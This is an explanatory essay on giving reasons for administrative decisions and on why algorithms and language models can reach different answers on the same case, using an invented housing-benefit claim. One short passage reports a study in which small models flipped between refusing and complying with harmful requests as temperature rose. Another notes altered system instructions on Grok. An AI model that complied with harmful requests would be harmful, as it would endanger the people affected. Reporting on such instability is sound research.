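# Non-deterministic algorithms in administrative decisions: giving reasons, choosing among valid outcomes and answering for the choice

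## Why must officials give reasons for their decisions?

Public authorities decide case by case who receives a benefit, licence, visa or grant. Many now use software to make these decisions, recommend an outcome to an official, or draft the letter announcing it. Some of this software is non-deterministic, meaning it can produce different answers for the same case. Other software always repeats its answer, but the authority could have chosen an equally accurate model that would have decided some cases differently. Most legal systems expect an authority to tell people why it decided as it did. Lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether an authority can honestly do so when the answer might have been different, and about who is responsible for the answer it settled on.

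Officials gave reasons for their decisions long before they used such software. The following case is invented, but the rules are real. A retired man in England rents a flat from his niece, who lives elsewhere. He applies to his local council for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Under *The Housing Benefit (Persons who have attained the qualifying age...) Regulations 2006*, as they stood in April 2013, the council must treat him as owing no rent, and so pay him nothing, if his tenancy "is not on a commercial basis". The man pays £60 a week for a flat that would rent for £150, he has no written agreement, and last winter his niece let two months of arrears pass without complaint. From these facts, the officer concludes that this is a family arrangement and refuses the claim.

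The council must then write to him. *The Housing Benefit Regulations 2006*, which cover people of working age, list what a decision letter must contain, and the pensioners' rules follow the same pattern. When the council refuses a claim on a ground like this one, the letter must give the reason. It must also tell the man that he can ask for a written statement of reasons, apply for a revision and, where the law allows, appeal.

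Real letters often tell people less than this suggests. Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, describes the usual letter refusing a social benefit as boilerplate that sets out the rules, says vaguely that the applicant's information did not fit the criteria, and explains how to reapply or appeal. Such a letter would not tell the man whether his claim failed because of the low rent, the missing agreement or the arrears. He would not know whether to collect evidence of local rents or bank statements showing that he later paid what he owed.

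So he asks for the statement of reasons. According to the housing charity Shelter's 2021 guide, *Housing benefit reconsiderations and appeals*, he has one month to request a reconsideration, and if the original letter gave no reasons, the month runs from the day the council supplies them. Herefordshire Council promises in *Appeal a Housing Benefit decision* that a different officer will reconsider the decision. If the council stands by its refusal, he can appeal to the independent First-tier Tribunal, whose written decision binds the council.

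The refusal is an administrative decision, meaning a binding decision by a public authority in an individual case. The duty to give reasons is the legal obligation to state the facts, rules and assessments on which such a decision rests. Here the facts are the rent and the arrears, the rule is the commercial-basis rule, and the assessment is the officer's view that the rental arrangement does not meet that rule.

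An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose among several lawful outcomes. The officer had little discretion, because refusal is automatic once the tenancy fails the test, although deciding whether it fails takes judgement. The same regulations require councils to pay the benefit directly to the landlord in some circumstances, but let them choose whether to do so in others.

In judicial review, a court examines whether a decision was lawful rather than deciding the case afresh. The tribunal can decide for itself whether the tenancy was commercial and replace the council's answer with its own, whereas a judge on judicial review asks whether the council applied the right test, fairly and rationally, and usually sends a flawed decision back to the council.

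### What the reasons are for

In 2017 the Court of Appeal considered whether an English council should have explained why it allowed a football stadium on protected Green Belt land, against its planning officer's advice. Lord Justice Elias set out the benefits of giving reasons in a passage that Public Law for Everyone's *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017) reprints. He wrote that reasons focus the decision-maker's mind and promote public confidence. They also help people judge whether a decision was lawful and challenge it if it was not, and they respect the individual's interest in understanding what has happened to him. His list combines four purposes that reasons can serve separately: letting the person understand and contest the decision, letting a court review it, disciplining the official's thinking, and showing respect for the person.

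People need to know the grounds for a decision to contest it. The Dutch foreign ministry refused Schengen visas to an Egyptian living in Egypt and a Syrian living in Saudi Arabia because other member states had objected. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 145/20* (2020), a state that refuses a visa in this way must name the objecting state and the specific ground of the objection. The judges wanted applicants to be able to defend their rights "in the best possible conditions" (quoted in Courthouse News). People also need reasons to decide whether going to court is worthwhile, an idea that goes back at least to the 1987 Heylens judgment, which Mashaw discusses in *Reasoned Administration* (2007). Reasons can also persuade someone to drop the matter. Ombudsman Saskatchewan's *Ensuring Procedural Fairness in Decision-Making* (2026) observes, from daily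 complaint work rather than measurement, that people more readily accept an unfavourable decision if they understand how the official reached it.

A reviewing court needs the reasons that actually led the decision-maker to the decision. Mashaw recounts the Overton Park case of 1971, in which the US Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway route without explaining his choice at the time. The government later produced sworn statements about his thinking, but the Supreme Court dismissed these as "post hoc rationalizations" and sent the case back for an inquiry in which the Secretary himself might have to testify.

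The UK Supreme Court took a similar view in Dover District Council v CPRE Kent (2017). Councillors had approved 521 homes in a protected landscape, although their officers had recommended a limit of 365 on the most sensitive site. The council admitted breaking a duty to publish its main reasons but argued that it could still supply them, though it had not tried to in the three years since granting permission. Lord Carnwath thought this showed how hard it is to reconstruct a committee's reasons from its minutes, and the court quashed the permission. His test was whether the material leaves "genuine as opposed to forensic doubt" about what the authority decided and why.

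The duty to give reasons disciplines officials before anyone reads those reasons. Lord Justice Sales, who sat with Elias in the stadium case, called the duty a way of ensuring that the decision-maker has carefully considered a sensitive matter. Ombudsman Western Australia's *Giving reasons for decisions* (2009) likewise says the duty gives officials a greater incentive to identify and assess the relevant issues rigorously. Both claims are plausible, but neither source provides data to support them.

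In advice reprinted in the New Law Journal, the eighteenth-century judge Lord Mansfield told a new colonial governor never to give reasons, because his judgment would probably be right and his reasons would certainly be wrong. If Mansfield was right about how good judgment works, written reasons are a poor record of it, and requiring them may interfere with it. Sales also worried that duties to give reasons might deter volunteers from serving on councils and slow down the planning system. Lord Carnwath answered in the Dover case that councillors need rational grounds anyway, so the only extra work is disclosing them.

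Courts mention respect for the person least among the purposes of giving reasons. Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, found that American and European judges almost always treat the right to reasons as a means to something else, such as a fair hearing or effective review. He thinks they miss what is most basic about it. An authority that coerces people without giving reasons treats each of them as "a mere object of the law or political power" and denies that they can reason for themselves. On this view, the retired man is owed an explanation even if the refusal was right and he will never appeal.

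Mashaw supports his view by citing duties to give reasons that the other purposes do not easily explain. The European treaties require reasons for general acts, many of which individuals cannot challenge in court. A concurring opinion in the US Supreme Court interpreted the federal procedure statute as requiring reasons in some cases where the person had no right to a hearing or to review of the decision's substance. This evidence is suggestive at best because, as Mashaw accepts, published reasons also help parliaments and voters monitor officials. The idea has lasted, however, and Kochan (2026) takes it up in an article that links reason-giving with the American Declaration of Independence.

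The example of the invented pensioner shows why these purposes need to be kept separate. Suppose a clerk who had no part in the decision later writes him an excellent letter setting out the rent, the arrears and the rule. He can use it to contest the refusal, and so can the tribunal, which decides afresh. But a court on judicial review would be examining grounds on which the decision was not based, and the letter would have come too late to improve the officer's thinking. It is debatable whether the letter shows him respect, since it gives him a justification he can argue with but misleads him about how the council treated him. If the officer instead wrote a careful and honest memorandum before deciding, but only a judge could read it, the memorandum would serve review and discipline well without telling the pensioner why he was refused. Similarly, a claim that software "gives reasons" can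 hold for one purpose and fail for another.

### How far the duty reaches

The duty to give reasons has constitutional rank in European Union law. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions" in the right to good administration (European Union, 2012). The article applies to the Union's institutions, bodies, offices and agencies. National authorities can also be required to give reasons when they apply EU law, as the Dutch ministry did in the visa cases. The reasons need not address every point raised, but they must be full enough for a court to check whether the decision is legal.

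Germany's Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 imposes a general duty to state the essential factual and legal grounds for a written or electronic decision. French constitutional law by itself requires reasons only for punitive sanctions. Legislation extends the duty to other decisions, first through a statute of 1979 and now also through a 2016 code on relations between the public and the administration, which requires a written account of the considerations of law and fact.

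In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the common law (the law developed by judges) contains no general duty to give reasons, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in the Dover case, but fairness can still require them. In the leading case, Doody, a prisoner serving a life sentence for murder was entitled to know why the Home Secretary had fixed his minimum term as he did, because without reasons the prisoner had virtually no means of telling whether the decision had gone wrong. In planning, Lord Carnwath expected the duty to arise typically where a council grants permission against its officers' advice, despite substantial public opposition, and in a major departure from policy. In the stadium case, Elias had been "strongly attracted" to a general duty but did not declare one.

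Particular statutes and regulations require reasons for many decisions, such as those on housing benefit, but not very systematically. Councils must always give reasons for refusing planning permission. They also had to summarise their reasons for granting it until 2013, when the government repealed that duty after complaints that it was "burdensome and unnecessary".

In the United States, the constitutional duty to give reasons applies only where a decision affects a person's interest in life, liberty or property. Courts then weigh that interest, the risk of error and the likely value of further safeguards against the burden on the government. The classic statement of the duty is in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), where the Supreme Court held that an official deciding on a welfare recipient's eligibility should state his reasons and indicate the evidence he relied on, but need not write a full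 opinion.

The Administrative Procedure Act also requires courts to set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. A court cannot do that without knowing what a decision was based on, so an agency that expects a challenge has a strong incentive to record its reasons when it makes the decision. Cane (2015) considers the American duty to give reasons stronger than its English and Australian counterparts, and attributes its strength to the importance of the administrative record in US law.

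American and European judges also insist on reasons because these let them check how an authority reached its decision and whether it stayed within the law. If they asked instead whether the outcome was sensible, they would risk making a policy decision that the legislature left to the authority. Mashaw observes that judges press hardest for explanation where the authority has the most expertise and the widest choice.

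### Programs that follow written rules and systems that learn

The software used in administrative decisions takes two broad forms. In a rule-based program, someone has written down every step. A housing benefit calculator takes the claimant's income, rent and household, applies the deductions and thresholds from the regulations, and produces a weekly amount. A person who can read the code can follow a claim through it line by line. If the amount is wrong, either the claimant's data were wrong or a programmer mistranslated the law, and it is possible to find out which.

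Developers build a learned system from examples, perhaps many thousands of past claims with their outcomes. A training procedure adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the system's outputs closely match those outcomes. Nobody writes a rule for how much a missing tenancy agreement should count against a claim. The effect of the missing agreement is spread across the numbers, and often even the developers cannot work it out from them. The large language models behind today's chatbots are also learned systems, trained mostly on text and able to write it.

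Authorities can put either kind to work at different points in a decision. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, use the term "automated decision-making" both for systems that produce a decision directly and for those that supply information on which a human then relies, wholly or in part. That is broader than the solely automated decisions to which EU data protection law attaches its stricter rules. For the retired man's claim the possibilities look like this:

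| Use | Rule-based program | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Calculates the award and issues it without an officer | Classifies the tenancy as non-commercial and triggers the refusal |
| Recommend | Flags every claim in which landlord and tenant are related | Scores the claim as resembling past refusals, for an officer to consider |
| Draft | Inserts the figures into a standard letter | Writes the paragraph explaining why the tenancy fails the test |

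In a rule-based system, the cause of an outcome and the reason for it are largely the same. If the program refused an application because the income exceeded the threshold, the letter can give exactly that as the ground. The cause and the reason can differ when the output came from the interaction of a great many numbers, because the letter must still explain the decision in terms of rent, arrears and regulation 9.

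Slosser does not find this troubling in itself. He argues that the law has only ever required a human caseworker to give a legal basis that the applicant can use in reapplying or appealing, not to describe what went on in her brain, and that the same standard should apply to machines. This is persuasive as an argument about contesting decisions. It is less relevant to the discipline that writing reasons imposes, because an official who signs a finished draft may not have done the thinking that writing it would have required. Slosser concedes that his standard assumes the explanations people get today are good enough, and that some applicants may reject from a machine the same words they would accept from a person.

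His comparison also leaves out a difference in how the two kinds of software behave. The benefit calculator will return the same amount every time the officer enters the same claim, unless someone has deliberately programmed it to include randomness. A learned system may give different results for the same claim, and even one that is consistent might have given a different result if its developers had trained it again.

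## Why can an algorithm give different answers to the same case?

Software is deterministic if it always gives the same answer to the same case, as the benefit calculator does. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) calls a process non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and reserves the term stochasticity for variation that people can analyse with probability theory. A lottery machine is stochastic because people can calculate the odds of each ball dropping, even though they can't predict which one will. Software results can also vary without any reliable odds. For example, PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building machine-learning systems, selects the fastest way to carry out a calculation while it runs, and that selection can alter the result. Engineers can measure how much past results varied, but they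 have no guarantee that future results will follow the same pattern.

Non-deterministic systems are often confused with probabilistic systems, which base their output on estimated likelihoods, and with opaque systems, whose workings people cannot follow. Neither property implies that the answer varies. Suppose a council trains a classifier, a learned system that sorts cases into categories, on its past housing benefit claims. For the retired man who rents from his niece, the classifier estimates a probability of 0.62 that the tenancy is not commercial, and the council's software flags every claim above 0.5. The system is probabilistic because it works with an estimate, and opaque because the estimate comes from thousands of internal numbers. But those numbers stay fixed once training ends, so the same claim will score 0.62 every time. A ten-line program that drew lots would be easy to understand,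 but its answer to the same claim could change from one run to the next.

### Training and the choice of a model

Developers introduce randomness into a learned system while building it. They usually start from random internal numbers and shuffle the training examples, and they may train on only a sample of the available cases. Many also use dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the system during training. Computers take this randomness from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces a random-looking sequence that is always the same for a given starting value, called a seed.

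Cooper and colleagues illustrate the effect with an invented credit-scoring system. Its developers run one training program many times on different subsets of the data, and each run produces a slightly different model. Two applicants therefore each have a range of possible scores, and the ranges overlap. Only some of the models would distinguish between the two applicants. Nobody can check which models are right, because there is no true credit score to compare them with.

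Fixing the seed does not always remove this variation. Cooper and colleagues describe experiments by Qian and others, who repeatedly trained models with the same procedure, data and seed. Measures of how fairly the models treated different groups varied by up to 12.6%. In some cases, one model met US legal thresholds for fairness while another trained the same way did not. These differences came from the software and hardware used for training.

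Engineers can remove much of this variation too. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, describes a team that recorded the random choices made in training, replaced the unstable software routines, and reproduced seven models exactly. According to PyTorch's guidance, as Hatta summarises it, training can be made repeatable only on one platform and one version of the software. Retraining the largest models costs so much that few outsiders could check whether they can be reproduced.

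After training, the authority or its supplier chooses one model to use. Cooper and colleagues use this step to qualify the philosophers Creel and Hellman's argument that an algorithm always gives the same result on the same inputs. That is true of the chosen model but not of the process that created it. If the classifier flags the retired man's tenancy, it will flag it every time, and the council will see consistent results. But another training run might have produced an equally accurate model that let his claim through, and nothing in his file would reveal this. Such disagreement between models is called predictive multiplicity, and researchers have measured how common it is.

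### Updates that nobody announces

Many organisations rent a language model from a provider instead of running their own. Their software sends each request over the internet to an address called an endpoint and receives text back. The provider can change the system behind the endpoint without telling its customers.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. The researchers asked each endpoint for a single token (a word or part of a word) and the probabilities used to choose it. These probabilities can shift even when the visible answer stays the same. By comparing each day's figures with the next day's, they identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Two providers declined to share details, and one of them said it makes changes regularly.

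Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, even though users might expect these models to be the most stable. An authority that runs a downloaded copy on its own machines can keep the version fixed, but it loses that control if it rents the same model from a provider.

Changes to a model's standing instructions can matter as much as changes to the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates put altered instructions into public use on Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The paper also proposes detecting changes cheaply by repeatedly sending a model inputs for which two answers are almost tied. Even a tiny alteration to the model then noticeably shifts how often it gives each answer. By the same logic, close claims are the most likely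 to be decided differently after an update. If the retired man asks for a reconsideration a month after his refusal, a council that rents its model may be using a different system without knowing it.

### How a language model picks a word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, it computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

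$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the scores, which gives the highest-scoring token a larger share of the probability, while raising it makes the shares more even.

Suppose the council asks a model to answer the retired man's claim in one word. At temperature 1, "grant" has a probability of 0.55 and "refuse" has 0.45, so their scores differ by about 0.2. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and writes "grant" if the number is below 0.55 and "refuse" otherwise. An officer who entered the claim a thousand times should expect about 550 grants and 450 refusals. The chance that any two runs contradict each other is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 49.5%.

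Changing the temperature gives these results for the same pair of scores:

| Temperature | Probability of "grant" | Probability of "refuse" | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 49.9% |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 49.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 48.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 20.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so the software instead skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. The man would then always get his benefit, at least in theory. His claim is equally strong in every row of the table, because the scores never change. The 0.55 is the probability that the model will produce a particular word, not that a tribunal would side with him, and it may or may not reflect the merits of his case.

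A stochastic process can be repeatable when someone controls its source of randomness. Hydari and Iqbal show that sampling produces the same text every time if the model, input, software and seed stay the same and the calculation itself is repeatable.

Real systems usually write more than one word, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early difference in phrasing can change the rest of the text. The consequences are larger in an agent, a system that uses a language model to take actions such as searching records. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that retrieves "active" entries in one run and "active" or "pending" entries in another. In a benefits office, a difference like that could determine whether the officer sees a document the claimant has just sent in. The records may also change between runs, so that the model receives a different input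 even though the official is looking at the same case.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether small language models consistently refused 876 harmful requests. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the rate at which one model, Llama 3.1 8B, flipped between refusing and complying from 5.1% to 23.6%. These percentages do not carry over to benefit claims, because the study tested harmful requests.

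An authority may be unable to choose the temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, on OpenAI's forum, a developer posted an error message stating that the model accepts only the default value of 1. TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model* quotes a notice from Anthropic that its Sonnet 5 model rejects any temperature other than the default, and OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models, lists the setting as removed from Claude Opus 4.7. Seeds are also becoming harder to set. A user asking *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* found that OpenAI had marked the option for withdrawal in one of its interfaces and left it out of a newer one.

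### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Even when providers let customers set a seed, they do not guarantee identical outputs. OpenAI tells developers that matching seeds and settings will make outputs "mostly" identical, and that it may change its server configuration a few times a year. Microsoft warns that some variation is still common even when the seed and the reported configuration both match.

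The cause is how computers round numbers. Suppose a machine can keep only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,230 plus 4 is 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real machines keep more digits, but they perform billions of additions, and the order of those additions can still affect the last digits of a token's score.

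A graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most language models, can repeat the same large multiplication a thousand times and get exactly the same result each time. The operations that a language model needs to produce text are repeatable in the same way. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, therefore rejects as incomplete the explanation many engineers used to give, that answers vary because these chips do many sums in parallel and may finish them in any order.

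The variation comes from other people's requests. To save time, a server processes several requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. A different batch size can change the order of addition. The size depends on how busy the server is, which the person sending a request cannot see or control. Engineers call a calculation batch-invariant if the result for one request stays the same whatever else is in the batch, and most of the standard software lacks this property.

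Whether such a server is non-deterministic depends on what counts as the input. Given exactly the same set of requests from all its users, it will return the same answers. But a claimant's case consists of his own facts, not the requests other users sent at the same moment, so from his side the server can give different answers to the same case.

Rounding differences would usually be too small to overturn a lead of 0.55 to 0.45, but they can reverse a near-tie. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, imagine a recipe in which the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with 0.499. A slight change in rounding reverses the order, and the software, which always chooses the more probable word, writes "butter". If the two words were "grant" and "refuse", whether the retired man received his benefit would depend on how many other people were using the server.

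Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company replaced the relevant parts of the software with batch-invariant versions and repeated the test, all 1,000 texts were identical.

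That first difference was harmless, since Queens is in New York City, but legal answers can differ in substance. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models of the time on 500 hard questions drawn from real court cases, asking which side should win. Even at temperature 0, the models sometimes chose different sides when asked exactly the same question again. Developers have since replaced those models, but greater capability alone does not make newer ones consistent, because the inconsistency arises partly in the servers.

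### What repeatability costs

Batch-invariant software is slower because it omits some of the shortcuts that make servers fast. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Researchers have since looked for ways to reduce the slowdown.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that rounding rarely changes a token. Its system generates text at full speed, then recalculates it in fixed-size chunks so that the sums always follow the same order. The server releases the text if the two versions match. Otherwise, it goes back to the last matching token, replaces the next one with the recalculated token and continues from there. In one test, more than half of the requests needed no correction.

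The main attraction of LLM-42 is that customers can ask for repeatability on individual requests. Gond and colleagues compared it with SGLang, a popular program for running language models, whose deterministic mode slowed processing by 24% to 36% in their main tests. In another test, where only one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode cut the speed for all eleven by 56%, while LLM-42 came within 3% of full speed.

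CORUN, a system built by Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), keeps the batch size constant instead. It processes each incoming prompt separately, then writes all the answers in a batch with a fixed number of places, for example 256, and fills any empty places with dummy entries. The software therefore always does its sums in the same order. CORUN handled 15% to 324% more text in a given time than batch-invariant software, though in most cases still less than standard software. When few requests are running, the server spends most of its computation on dummy entries. CORUN would therefore suit an agency reassessing thousands of claims overnight, but not a small council processing claims one by one on its own machine.

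Neither of these teams proved that its code behaves as intended in every situation, but Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, verified much of their system with software that checks mathematical proofs. They also tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular program. With one small model, three of the four setups gave exactly the same scores however the server organised the work, but with another model all four showed differences. Different scores do not always change the text, but they mean that a mode labelled "deterministic" may not guarantee a repeatable answer. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It produced text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, but was slower than SGLang's and slower than standard software.

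All these guarantees hold only if the model, the software and the type of hardware stay the same. To rerun a decision two years later, an authority would need to have kept all of them, along with the exact text that went into the model. For an authority that runs its own system, the slower processing looks like a small expense next to the cost of an officer's time. An authority that rents a model can get repeatable answers only if the provider offers them.

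### The case against forcing one answer

Joshi and colleagues think engineers are wrong to make a language model give a single answer, because the model represents a range of possible answers with different probabilities and a single answer conceals that range. They report that models which looked reliable when tested once per question often failed when the researchers reworded the question or sampled several answers. Single-answer tests also missed rare but dangerous outputs.

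At temperature 0, the model outputs "grant" both for a claim where that word has a probability of 0.55 and for one where it has a probability of 0.99, so an officer cannot tell from the output that the first claim was close. A hundred samples at temperature 1 would make the difference obvious and might prompt her to examine the first claim herself.

This is a good argument for testing systems with repeated samples and showing officials how far the answers vary, but a much weaker one for letting a random draw settle the claim. The council could take a hundred samples to measure the variation and still use a repeatable procedure to produce the answer it sends to the officer. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from the accidental variation caused by rounding and batching, which gives the officer no useful information about the claim. They don't require identical wording and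 would accept either a stable spread of answers over many runs or a stable meaning. A benefit claimant should be able to expect at least a stable meaning, so that the wording of a refusal might change between runs but not whether he gets the money.

Running one model repeatedly on the same case also reveals only part of the uncertainty. The model may output "refuse" in each of a hundred runs when another model from the same training process would have output "grant". Cooper and colleagues want lawyers to consider the whole range of outcomes that a training process could have produced for a person.

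### A repeatable answer still needs a reason

Qin and colleagues point out that a system can be consistently wrong. Their extreme example is a program that returns zeros whatever the input. Similarly, a benefits office program that refused every claim would pass any test of repeatability, but the retired man could not learn from its output why his tenancy failed.

A more realistic system could have the same defect. Suppose the council leaves the temperature at 1 but uses each claim's reference number as the seed. With everything else held fixed, the man's claim gets the same answer however often an officer enters it. But if he had applied a day later and received a different number, the same facts might have led to the opposite result. Although the council could truthfully tell him that its system is repeatable, it could not point to anything about his rent, missing agreement or arrears that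 explained why he lost and someone in the same position won.

Temperature 0 with batch-invariant software avoids this unfairness, because two claims with the same wording will get the same answer. In a near-tie, however, the result may still depend on the order in which the software adds its numbers. An engineer chose that order for consistency or speed, and the housing benefit regulations don't address it.

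Repeatability does make it easier to investigate a decision. An officer could rerun the man's claim with a written agreement added, or with the rent raised from £60 to £150, and know that any change in the answer came from the change in the facts. She might find that the missing agreement made the difference, which would help her understand how the system works. But the man is entitled to know why, under the regulations, the lack of a written agreement means his tenancy is not on a commercial basis. She would still have to work that out and be prepared to defend it before the tribunal.

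## How often would an equally good system have decided otherwise?

Rerunning the retired man's claim shows the officer only how one model treats it. To find out how other equally accurate models would treat it, researchers build many of them and count how many give each answer.

### Measuring disagreement between good models

Computer scientists call a collection of equally good models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. The usual definition starts from the model with the lowest error rate on some set of cases, $h^*$, and adds every model $h$ of the same type that satisfies

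$$L(h) \le L(h^*) + \varepsilon$$

where $L$ is the error rate and $\varepsilon$ is a margin that someone has to choose. If the council's best possible classifier gets 15% of past claims wrong and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every classifier that gets at most 16% wrong.

For most types of model, nobody can list the whole set. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) explains that the most common approach is to retrain from different random starting points and keep the models that fall within the margin. If models in the set disagree about a person (predictive multiplicity), the outcome depends on an arbitrary choice of model as well as on the evidence. A person contesting the decision would want to know that.

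In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring this for one person by self-consistency, the probability that two models drawn at random from the same training process produce the same decision for that person. If a share $p$ of the models outputs "grant" and the rest output "refuse", two random models both output "grant" with probability $p^2$ and both output "refuse" with probability $(1-p)^2$, so self-consistency is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.

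| Share of models answering "grant" | Calculation | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 + 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 0.9025 + 0.0025 | 0.905 |

The scale runs from 0.5 to 1, because half of all pairs of models still agree when the models split evenly. A score of 0.7 is therefore worse than it sounds, and means that about 18% of the models would have given the other answer. The measure also doesn't account for accuracy, so a person whom every model misjudges has a perfect score of 1.

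Cooper and colleagues trained 100 simple models on different samples of COMPAS, a much-studied American dataset on reoffending. All 100 predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split evenly on another. The researchers also trained 101 models of a more complex type and measured self-consistency, the chance that two such models agree about a person. It was below 0.7 for about half the people in the test and close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter, so for that quarter either prediction was about equally likely, depending on which model was chosen.

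### When models share their mistakes

A newer study, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), found much less disagreement. It examined RisCanvi, which Catalonia's prisons have used since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. Courts consider its assessments when deciding on parole. The researchers turned the legal definition of reoffending into a program, checked its results against those of specialists in the justice department, and applied it to 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. Each record contained 43 facts about the inmate, such as level of education and age at the start of criminal activity. The researchers built their models from earlier releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

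Their models were scorecards, which add up points for facts about a person and predict reoffending if the total passes a threshold. In each of ten runs, an optimisation program first looked for an accurate scorecard. It then searched among scorecards with error rates within one percentage point of the first one's for those whose mistakes fell most evenly across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The researchers also required that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's score. Together, the ten runs produced 78 scorecards, any of which the prisons could plausibly have adopted.

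Singh and Castillo also calculated how bad the disagreement could have been. Suppose ten models each get 30% of cases wrong. If they are all wrong about the same people, they agree about everyone. If the mistakes spread evenly instead, three models are wrong about each person and seven are right, so 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree and average agreement falls to 53%. No other arrangement produces more disagreement. For $K$ models, with $\mu$ of them wrong about the average person, the minimum is

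$$\text{average self-consistency} \ge 1 - \frac{\mu(K-\mu)}{K(K-1)/2}$$

with a small upward correction if $\mu$ is not a whole number. Scorecards from the first stage of the search got about 35% of the people released in 2019 wrong. For 78 scorecards with that error rate, average agreement could in theory be as low as 54%.

The actual figure was 91%, and all 78 scorecards agreed about nearly 70% of the people, even though they weighted the same facts very differently. The scorecards disagreed far less often than they were likely to be wrong, so they must have misjudged many of the same people. High agreement means that decisions are less arbitrary, but it doesn't help an inmate whom all 78 scorecards wrongly label a likely reoffender.

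The disagreement was also concentrated in a minority of people. If the scorecards agreed perfectly on 70% of people and overall agreement was 91%, agreement on the remaining 30% averaged only about 70%, which corresponds to a split of roughly four scorecards to one. That group contained more than 550 people, and at least one scorecard in the pool would have given each of them a different prediction.

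Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements on fairness and rehabilitation may have left less room for disagreement than there was in earlier studies. They tested one prison system and one type of model. They also sampled the Rashomon set rather than searching all of it, so a scorecard they missed might have reversed other predictions.

For the contested cases, they propose giving each inmate the lowest score that any scorecard in the pool assigns him, following the criminal-law principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour. In the 2019 test, this wrongly labelled 28% of those who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for the first-stage scorecards, but it also missed 31% of actual reoffenders instead of 17%. An authority could also search the same pool for a model that produced the results it wanted.

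### When the starting point changes the answer

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured how much can depend on the random numbers alone. They trained 1,500 neural networks to read medical images such as X-rays and breast ultrasounds, with 50 copies for each combination of image type and network design. The 50 copies in each set differed only in the random starting numbers of the last layer.

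Some copies scored up to 16 percentage points higher than others on breast ultrasounds. But when the researchers tested whether such gaps could be due to chance, they could show only two of the models in their main experiments to be worse than the best of their group. "Equally valid" here means that the researchers could not show a difference, which is a looser standard than the one-point margin in the Catalan study. Choosing the copy with the best validation score did not help much, because that score was a poor predictor of performance on new images.

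The share of images on which at least two copies disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one design reading blood cells to 50% for another reading breast ultrasounds. Disagreement was lowest where the models were most accurate. Copies can disagree about an image only if at least one of them is wrong. In theory, two independently trained copies of a neural network whose confidence matches how often it is right should disagree about as often as a single copy is wrong. The Catalan scorecards, which are a different kind of model, disagreed much less often than that.

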